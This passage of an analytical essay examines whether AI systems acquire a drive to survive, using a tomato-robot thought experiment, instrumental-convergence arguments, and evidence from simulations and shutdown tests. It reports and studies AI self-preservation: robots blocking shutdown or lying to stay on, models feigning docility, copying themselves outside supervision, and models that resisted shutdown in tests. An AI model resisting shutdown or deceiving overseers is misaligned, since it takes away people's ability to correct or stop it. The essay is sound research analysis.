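| As many as possible, counting only those it picks with the farmer's permission | 60 | 40 |

In the second row, one of the two robots will pick 60 kilograms in the afternoon either way, so the first would only waste part of its morning by resisting shutdown. In the third, the first robot's goal ends at noon. In the last, accepting shutdown is part of its goal, because tomatoes it picks after blocking the switch don't count.

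The last goal still has a loophole. Suppose the robot could pick 5 kilograms less and use the time to talk to the farmer, with an even chance of persuading him to leave it on. It would then expect to pick 85 kilograms (55 + 0.5 × 60), all with his permission. That is harmless if its arguments are honest, but the goal as stated would reward persuading him with lies just as much.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes earlier proposals to make agents indifferent to interruption. The farmer could, for instance, credit the robot with the 60 kilograms it would have picked if he hadn't switched it off. It would score 120 by accepting shutdown, 115 by stopping to persuade him and 100 by trying to block the switch, so it would keep picking tomatoes until he switched it off. But the robot would also have no reason to repair a broken switch, even though the farmer might need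 it.

Even a strong reason to continue differs from an animal's wish to live. Bostrom points out that a program can often copy itself or move to another body, so it need not care about any particular body. If the farmer's robot could send its program to a faster robot, it would have no reason to mind if he scrapped the old one, because the new one would keep picking tomatoes.

### How far the argument reaches

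Philosophers have recently questioned how many goals give an agent a reason to survive. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Survival could likewise be useful to a machine but not worth the effort of securing it. If a robot is sent to fetch milk as soon as possible, for example, stopping to acquire resources or improve itself first will only delay it.

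Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. He concludes that we should put the probability of her choosing to promote her own survival at no more than 50%. Whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each one.

The odds might be higher, because agents with opposite goals can both have a reason to stay switched on. For example, a robot that wanted as few tomatoes as possible could use the afternoon to uproot the plants. Gallow partly allows for this, since he finds that even with random desires, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later.

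Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets Sia choose later among three others. If her desires are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a 75% chance that she will want to stay on. If staying on led to only one outcome, the chance would be 50%. Gallow notes that keeping choices open isn't the same as surviving, although in a particular decision the same option may do both.

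He also finds that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that preserve her present desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the second finding, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent also has less reason to ensure its own survival, since its future self may have different goals.

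Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Omohundro and Bostrom. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to make them more or less likely. On a simplifying assumption, an agent that survives can always get the result it would have got by being destroyed, by doing nothing, and it may be able to get something better. Good's proof about free information works in much the same way. Tarsney concludes that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that strictly adds to what it can do.

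However, he thinks this often won't help us predict what an agent will do, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. If the farmer's robot had to choose between a bigger battery and a longer arm, we couldn't say which would give it more power without knowing what it wanted to do. The prediction is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power. That much power would let it achieve nearly any goal, so we would need to know much less about its goal to predict that it would take the chance.

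Random goals are a way of representing ignorance, but developers don't choose goals at random. People give AI systems tasks, and a system asked for a translation has very little reason to make sure it is still running tomorrow, while one asked to run a business for ten years has much more. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) supports Gallow's view that the argument needs more substantial assumptions about the agents and their motivations. The tomato example fits this view, because changing only a detail of the robot's goal or situation removed its reason to resist.

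### Selection among machines

Zador and LeCun's third premise, that AI systems don't go through natural selection, may stop being true. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who works on AI safety, argued that competition between companies already subjects AI systems to it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain that he relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems differ, companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest, and new versions resemble old ones. Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish machines, as it usually favours selfish animals.

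Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and people currently decide which AI systems to copy. Developers also design large changes and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas natural selection works mostly on small inherited differences. Boudry and Friederich therefore regard today's AI systems as domesticated.

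They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select AI systems for killing. Breeding can also produce unintended traits. Heylighen notes that people select AI systems for pleasing users, which makes the systems submissive but also inclined to flatter. As a result, some systems have encouraged users' delusions.

A trait that pleases users can also help a system stay in use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they missed it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. This is a kind of selection, but it doesn't imply that GPT-4o wanted to stay. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about cocker spaniels. People's liking for floppy ears explains the trait more simply than the idea that a spaniel's genes trick people into copying them.

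A machine that wanted to survive might pretend to be docile while its developers were choosing which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich reply that such pretence can't explain how selection made the machine selfish, because the machine would already have to be somewhat selfish to pretend. But the instrumental argument, which they deliberately set aside, could explain how the pretence begins. A robot that cared only about tomatoes would have a reason to hide this from a farmer who wanted to replace it, and it could pass his test without any earlier selection for selfishness.

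Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favor AI systems that avoid deletion if people lost control of them. A domestic animal goes feral when it escapes and chooses its own mates, and an AI system would go feral if it copied itself without human supervision, as a computer virus does. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time or money, those best at avoiding deletion would become more common. No copy would need to understand why it resisted deletion, just as the mice that took shelter early didn't need to know about descendants. Intelligent machines might instead plan their own successors, in which case Boudry and Friederich think selection would no longer be blind.

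### Drives learned from human writing

Language models might acquire drives in another way, because they learn from text written by creatures that evolved. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) suggests that people's writing about decisions reflects habits of thought that helped their ancestors survive. A model trained to predict that writing may pick up those habits, much as a child can learn to fear wolves from stories without ever meeting one. If so, evolution could give machines drives indirectly, contrary to what Zador and LeCun argue, even if they are right that no machine has evolved.

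Heylighen agrees that models absorb human values from text, but doesn't think they absorb a drive to survive. A living thing has to rebuild itself continually from food, water and air, and it dies if it stops. He thinks this is why animals care what happens to them. An AI system produces answers for its users, and staff at a data centre keep it running. If the electricity failed, the system would stop without having tried to prevent the failure. He says it has no inherent values, only "acquired preferences" that a user's request activates.

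This is a reason to doubt that a language model fears being switched off, but not to doubt that it could act to prevent it. The farmer's robot needs no metabolism to infer that it can't pick tomatoes while it is off. Heylighen separately replies to that argument that an agent guided by one fixed goal can't be flexible enough to cope with the real world, partly because of the frame problem. But an agent with several goals can also have a reason to continue, as the woman who was compiling a dictionary did.

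If language models write whatever would plausibly come next, as Heylighen says, they could also behave as if they were afraid. A plea for survival is unlikely to come up in an ordinary conversation about gardening, but it is quite likely in a story about a computer whose crew is about to disconnect it, since people have been writing such stories for decades. A model that can only write would do no more than produce the plea, but one that can also run programs or send messages might act on it.

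### A struggle for energy

Masumori and Ikegami tested eight language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by having them control characters in a simulated world. Each character used up energy over time and died when it ran out. It could look for more, share energy with others, reproduce, or kill another character and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the models but didn't tell them to survive or give them any other aim.

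In the harshest test, two characters stood side by side with little energy and no source of more. The researchers used the usual instructions, but in some runs they added a sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows how often five of the models attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Shared when told it was a game |
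|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because the attacks mostly stopped when an extra sentence gave the model reason to think it was only playing. But judging by the percentages, there were probably only six trials of each kind, with attacks in five of the six without the sentence and one of the six with it. Even if the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

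Role-play is another explanation. GPT-4o was in no danger, because it would keep running on OpenAI's computers even if its character starved. It was choosing what a character would do next. A description of starvation and killing may suggest a desperate character, and the word "game" a different one, which would explain why a single sentence could matter so much. Masumori and Ikegami could reply that a model with a survival instinct might treat the character's death as its own, but this experiment can't show whether GPT-4o does.

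The differences between models also make it doubtful that they share a survival instinct. All eight learned from large amounts of human writing, but only three attacked in this test. Masumori and Ikegami say that every model showed some survival-oriented behaviour, but their definition includes caring for the group and producing offspring as well as protecting oneself. This definition is so broad that it is hard to imagine how a model without a survival instinct would behave.

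In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told the models to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight always complied. When the route crossed a poison zone and the researchers warned the models that stepping on it would soon kill the character, four complied only a third of the time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that these models put survival ahead of their task.

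The instructions don't make clear whether a character can reach the treasure before the poison kills it, so a model might avoid the poison only to get the treasure. Three models always entered the zone, but they advanced only 6.7 squares on average, whereas GPT-4.1 advanced 14 on the safe route, which suggests that their characters died on the way. If so, a model that cared only about the treasure would have had no better reason to enter the poison than one that wanted to live. In a clearer test, the instructions would state that the character could deliver the treasure before dying.

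### Fear, planning or habit

The same difficulty affects research on whether models protect themselves in more realistic work. According to Chin, some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, and clearer instructions reduced this but did not end it.

Some of the resistance may therefore have come from models misunderstanding what people wanted, though this explanation is less convincing where the resistance continued despite clear instructions. Chin also describes a suggestion that models learn to resist during training on mathematics and programming. This training mainly rewards correct final answers, so it may teach models to get around obstacles. A model with this habit might treat an instruction to stop as another obstacle, even if it had no fear of death and no plan that depended on survival.

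*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and describes the evidence as weak but positive. In one study, models sometimes justified their behaviour by citing the good of an organisation rather than any wish of their own to continue. The review concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether the models were protecting themselves as a means to a goal or merely reacting to the design of the scenarios. Neither study looked for subtler signs, such as a model hiding its abilities or gathering resources well before any threat.

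Researchers could run tests to tell some of these explanations apart. One test is to offer a model a better replacement. The farmer's robot would make way for a second robot that will pick the afternoon's tomatoes, because its goal is to get the tomatoes picked, not to survive. A model that had absorbed something like a fear of death would resist even if its replacement were certain to finish the job. A model playing a part would behave differently if researchers kept the facts the same but changed the style of the story. If a model merely had a habit of getting round obstacles, it would be just as likely to get round a locked file or a spending limit as an instruction to shut down.
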